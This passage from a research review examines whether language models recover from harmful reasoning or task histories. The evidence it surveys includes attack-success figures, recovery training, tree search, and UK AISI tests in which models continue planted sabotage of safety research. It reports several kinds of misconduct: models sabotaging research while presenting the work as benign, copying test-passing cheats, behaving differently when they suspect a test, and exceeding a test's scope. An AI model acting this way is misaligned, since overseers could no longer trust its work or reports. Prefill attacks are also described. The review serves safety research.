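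Interventions at either end of the reasoning made models safer. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the marker that closes the reasoning. Switching off a small share of these heads, selected at a threshold of 3%, brought attack success below 10%. Yang's team imposed a single safety-related word at the start of the reasoning, which cut attack success on StrongReject from 37.4% to 4.5% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the smaller. Imposing eight tokens instead of one reduced it slightly less, to 10.5% and 24.6%.

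These interventions show that both places can affect the answer, but not that the original failure began at either one, because a strong push toward safety might work at many points. Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short reduced the late drop and increased refusals, so what happens at the closing marker depends partly on the text before it.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the model's written reasoning from that of changes to its internal state. They altered the internal state of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to make it comply with requests it had refused. This reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when the researchers removed it, so the reasoning had been reinforcing the refusals. Letting the model write new reasoning in its altered state reversed 94%. When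 the researchers restored the model's normal state but kept the new reasoning, 48% of that effect remained.

The last figure matters most for search, because a search passes only text from one step to the next. If a branch contains reasoning that favors compliance, an unaltered model may continue in that direction. But an artificially altered model wrote this reasoning, so the experiment does not show how often an unaltered model would write it.

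### Practice on flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues began their reinforcement learning experiments by testing how much reasoning taken from one model can influence another. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe and the safest of five DeepSeek models and had every model continue from each. The table shows the share of safe answers to 313 harmful requests.

| Model continuing | Its usual reasoning | Start from the 1.5B model | Start from the 32B model |
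|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The 1.5B and 32B models behaved almost as usual when they continued from their own words, so supplying a prefix made little difference by itself, and the source of the text mattered much more. Qwen3-4B became less safe even with reasoning from the 32B model, perhaps because Qwen3-4B's own reasoning was already safer.

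Peng and colleagues' remedy, like recovery training for ordinary answers, was to start models on flawed text during training. They did this for half of the safety requests. The flawed reasoning was unsafe for harmful requests and needlessly cautious for harmless ones, so the model also had to learn to abandon unnecessary refusals.

The benefit also appeared when the models wrote all of their own reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the 8-billion-parameter model answered safely 88.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% after standard reinforcement learning. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 91.7% and 77.6%. The smaller model also became more helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous, scoring 91.9% compared with 78.0%.

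The researchers also tested a more extreme case, replacing the entire trace with unsafe reasoning and letting the model write only the answer. The trained models still gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after standard reinforcement learning. Recovery therefore did not depend on having room for more reasoning. In training, results improved as the flawed starts were lengthened to 500 words, but declined at 700.

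Kim and Kumar train a model to recover from harmful reasoning that it produces itself. On harmful requests, their method rewards the model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and for giving a safe answer. When they applied the combined reward to every token, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response made training stable. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, was comparable to a 7-billion-parameter model trained by an earlier method and resisted harmful reasoning imposed on it better than models that avoid such reasoning.

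A model like this could be awkward to combine with step-level search. A scoring function that evaluates only the text so far would rate the model's exploratory reasoning as unsafe, even when the model was about to abandon it. Removing those branches would discard the behavior that training was meant to produce.

### Tree search for safer reasoning

A search over reasoning steps can also produce training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples, written by GPT-4o, that divide the reasoning into titled steps. They then ran Monte Carlo tree search over steps that the model sampled itself. The model also rated each final answer for safety $S$ and helpfulness $H$, both between −1 and 1, and the search used the reward

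$$R=S\cdot H+2S=S(H+2)$$

Because $H+2$ is never below 1, every safe answer gets a positive reward and every unsafe answer gets a negative one. A plain refusal with $S=1$ and $H=-0.5$ scores 1.5, while a detailed harmful answer with $S=-1$ and $H=1$ scores −3. The search passes these rewards back to the reasoning steps that led to each answer.

Next, the researchers used DPO to train the model on pairs of better and worse steps that followed the same earlier reasoning. When DPO compares whole answers, a model can lower the loss by changing only the opening. Here the earlier reasoning is shared, so only changes within the step affect the loss. The model could still concentrate its changes on the first few tokens of each step, but many steps begin well into the reasoning.

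The researchers repeated the search and training three times. The table shows the model's average StrongReject score against two kinds of attack, where 1 is the safest possible score.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 |
| After fine-tuning on written reasoning | 0.65 |
| After first round of search and training | 0.70 |
| After second round | 0.80 |
| After third round | 0.88 |
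| Third round with beam search while answering | 0.94 |

About half of the improvement from training came before any search. The second and third rounds also added attack requests to the training data, so not all of the later gains came from better reasoning steps. In a fairer test, which used the same number of examples from the same search trees, step-level training scored slightly higher than DPO on complete responses (0.70 compared with 0.67).

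For the last row, a reward model trained on the search trees scored partial reasoning while the model answered. Beam search, which branches from partial reasoning, raised the score by about the same amount as best-of-N sampling, which starts again for each answer. This fits the finding that outcomes often settle early, although the score was already so high that neither method had much room to improve it.

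### Which results apply to a model's own branches

Ri and colleagues' resampling applies most directly to search because the models wrote every partial trace themselves. It suggests that most branches made after the first fifth of the reasoning will end the same way, but it doesn't show how often a wide search would find an exception. The *SAFECHAIN* table and Kim and Kumar's measurements also concern reasoning the models sampled, but they show only correlations. Peng and colleagues also tested models without supplying the start of the reasoning, and found that recovery training can make the reasoning models write themselves safer.

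Researchers imposed the borrowed openings, single safety words and empty reasoning traces on the models. These experiments show that reasoning text can change an answer once it is in place, but not how often a model would write that text on its own.

*Thought Branches* and *STAIR* come closest to search-selected reasoning, since in both the model proposed the text and another process chose it. Both selected for safer behavior, so they didn't test how a model responds when a scoring function favors harmful reasoning at successive steps.

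## Agents that start from the middle of a task

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, running commands or editing files and reading the results before choosing its next action. Most of the experiments so far used requests that a model should refuse. But the tasks people give agents are usually acceptable, and the danger is in how an agent might carry them out. For instance, an agent told to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or quietly delete the failing test.

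An opening refusal gives no protection when the task itself is harmless, because the agent should accept it. A harmful option may appear only after hours of work, so safety depends on whether the model's training still influences its choices at that point. The risk also grows with the number of steps. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut with probability 0.001 at each step will take at least one in 9.5% of 100-step tasks.

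Agents usually begin a new turn after each result, and safety training has the most influence at the start of a turn. But a model may have learned to refuse at that point mainly in response to harmful requests, and an acceptable task includes no such request.

Recent models sometimes choose harmful means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a training run in which the model overwrote a collaborator's code fix without asking, on the grounds that the changes weren't "real". In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of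 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internal state indicates that it detects that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. A model can detect a problem and still continue, as with the harm signal in the middle of an answer.

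### Taking over a sabotage attempt

The most direct test of a model placed in the middle of harmful work is UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the threat as an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company that sabotages safety research, making current and future models more dangerous. The institute built 297 scenarios in which a model does safety research without human help, and tested four Claude models, two of them before release.

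In the first part, the models started each task from the beginning. The second part, the continuation evaluation, worked as follows:

1. A separate model wrote a realistic record of an agent sabotaging a research task, including its reasoning and actions.
2. The researchers cut this record at various points.
3. The tested model received the shortened record as its own history and carried on with the task.
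4. Other language models, with human review, judged whether it exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

The institute also checked for cases where a model's reasoning and output don't match because it reasons about sabotage but presents its work as benign. The last column below gives the share of continued attempts with this mismatch. The institute gives a range of 5% to 8% for the two older models, and the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* gives the figure for each.

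| Model | Began sabotage unprompted | Continued sabotage | Mismatch when continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | – |

The zeros in the first column are reassuring, but they don't rule out rare sabotage. If a model faced each scenario once and had a 1% chance of sabotage each time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused the research tasks, so refusals at the start had little effect on their results.

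Multiplying the last two columns suggests that Mythos Preview continued the sabotage while hiding it in about 4.6% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. These figures are rough, because the institute measured the mismatch only where the earlier history contained reasoning about sabotage. The institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview differs so much. In a search, a scoring function based only on the output could rate such a branch as honest work.

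The institute considers the continuation results less direct evidence about risk than the unprompted ones, because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. It could if it takes over a task that another model started. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to begin it in situations the tests don't cover, but the institute says this relationship is still unclear. The 7% figure also doesn't show how often Mythos Preview would continue sabotage it had started itself. That rate could be much higher, because whatever led the model to start would probably still be present at the next step.

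### Why prefilled harmful answers succeed more often

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers about half the time when its response was forced to begin with a harmful opening, and this technique still works against many current open models. The continuation rates are far lower, but the two tests differ in ways that could produce a large gap even with the same model.

Prefilling tests and the continuation evaluation differ most in what the model is asked to do. In a prefilling test, the user asks for something harmful, so the request and the prefix both favor a harmful answer. In the continuation evaluation, the assigned task is useful research, which the sabotage undermines. A model that is only trying to do the task well therefore has a reason to abandon the sabotage, whether or not its safety training applies partway through a task.

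An agent also has more options for its next step than a model halfway through a harmful answer, where the obvious continuation is to finish the answer. Halfway through a sabotaged research project, an agent can run another experiment or write up its results without advancing or repairing the sabotage. Only active continuation counts toward the 7%, so the other 93% may include runs in which Mythos Preview left earlier damage in place and didn't mention it.

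It also matters where the model takes over. Anthropic distinguishes full-turn prefilling, which inserts completed turns into a conversation, from partial-turn prefilling, which leaves the last turn for the model to finish. It calls partial-turn prefilling more powerful. The Llama experiment used partial turns. When one of the institute's cuts came after a completed action, the model could start a new turn.

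The models, prefixes and judges differ as well, so the difference between the rates wouldn't measure progress in safety training. A fair comparison would test the same model both ways, though even then neither rate would measure how deep the model's alignment is.

Like the averages for partial reasoning, the 7% rate doesn't determine how often a search would find continued sabotage. If Mythos Preview had the same 7% chance of continuing the sabotage in every history, at least one of four sampled continuations would do so 25% of the time. If it always continued the sabotage in 7% of the histories and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 7% however many continuations were sampled.

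### Recognizing a test or a borrowed history

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data. In the paper that accompanies the institute's summary, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to suggest, unprompted, that it might be in a test. This makes its score of zero harder to interpret.

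This kind of awareness has grown since. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in Anthropic's analysis, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behavior changes as a result.

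peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure such a change. In one coding environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but a fivefold difference is large enough to matter for any continuation test of recent models.

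A model might also notice that it did not write the earlier text attributed to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues altered models' earlier answers to contradict the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the change in 9% to 35% of cases and never flagged an unaltered answer. Models also often moved back toward their usual answers without reporting anything unusual. Mismatches in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while mismatches with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

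Kirk and colleagues found little awareness that the history was borrowed in any of the four models in the sabotage tests. The models are therefore less likely to have rejected the history for that reason, but this doesn't rule out the silent return that Wang and colleagues observed. *Thought Branches* found that sentences a model had sampled itself influenced its later reasoning more than inserted ones did. A model might therefore continue a sabotaged history more often if it was selected from the model's own output than if another model wrote it, although the model would seldom produce such a history.

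### Copying a cheat that passed

Coding experiments give stronger evidence that a history can change what a model does next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Vaid told them not to special-case the test or tamper with it. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

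Many agents also saw a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check labeled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

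The model's parameters and the rule against cheating stayed the same, so the rise came from the record. The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat might suggest to the agent that cheating is allowed, or it might only show the agent how to pass. The evidence supports both explanations. When there was no cheat to copy, telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. When there was an accepted cheat to copy, 96% of agents copied it, and 68% still did after a note in the record that an audit had reversed its acceptance.

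The actual author of a cheat made more difference than the apparent one. All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did so when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. In another comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that an agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. This fits the finding from *Thought Branches*, although here the agents were reading a file, not continuing their own words.

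In a step-level search, a score based on passing tests would serve the same role as the "accepted" label. The search would favor a branch because its cheat passed, and that cheat would stay in the prefix for every later step. Vaid's results suggest that having the cheat in the prefix could make further cheating more likely even before the next round of selection. Among agents that moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if they had not.

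When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of this difference disappeared. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the influence of a bad history, as long as the notes don't pass it on.

Rejecting a cheat is less effective if agents can still see it afterwards. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A tree search should avoid this problem, because the prefixes of surviving branches normally don't include discarded branches. But an agent that continues in the same conversation after a rejection still has the rejected attempt in its context.

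Text in the history can also improve behavior. When a team's record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest teammate, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. But when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and cheating on one is less serious than sabotage. The experiments also didn't vary how far into a response the model was, so they show that context can override a rule but not that safety training weakens as a response goes on.

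### Prefilled histories in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic tests its models on histories they didn't write. For the Sonnet 5 system card, an investigator model ran about 2,900 sessions with each tested model, and a judge model scored the results. The investigator could write the tested model's earlier turns. One measure covers harmful behavior after the investigator inserted harmful turns attributed to the tested model.

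Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to this than Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic describes the absolute rate as low. Sonnet 5 did better on most other measures of alignment, including overall resistance to misuse. A model can therefore improve from an ordinary start without improving from a harmful one, and an audit that always began with a clean conversation would have missed the decline. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model would fail in practice.

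The audit also used histories from real sessions, which are more realistic than invented ones, though the sessions did not necessarily involve the model under test. Some scenarios continued sessions in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. Another 86 began with sessions that offered unusually good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work.

### Which models still accept prefilling

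According to the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic has withdrawn partial-turn prefilling from general use for Claude Opus 4.6 and every newer model, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Attempting to prefill Fable 5.1 returns an error, as it did on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.2 adds a restriction on editing the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a program that sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it must not change the instructions, tools and messages that came before that reasoning, or the request can fail.

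These restrictions mainly affect text imposed on the model, whereas a step-level search continues from text the model wrote itself. An outside developer should still be able to sample several candidates for an agent's next turn, keep the best and continue from it, because this doesn't edit the history. But the developer can no longer branch from the middle of a turn.

Restrictions on the public interface also don't apply to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's investigator could still prefill Sonnet 5's turns months after outside users had lost the feature for new models. A developer that uses search internally to solve hard problems or produce training data can likewise branch from any token.
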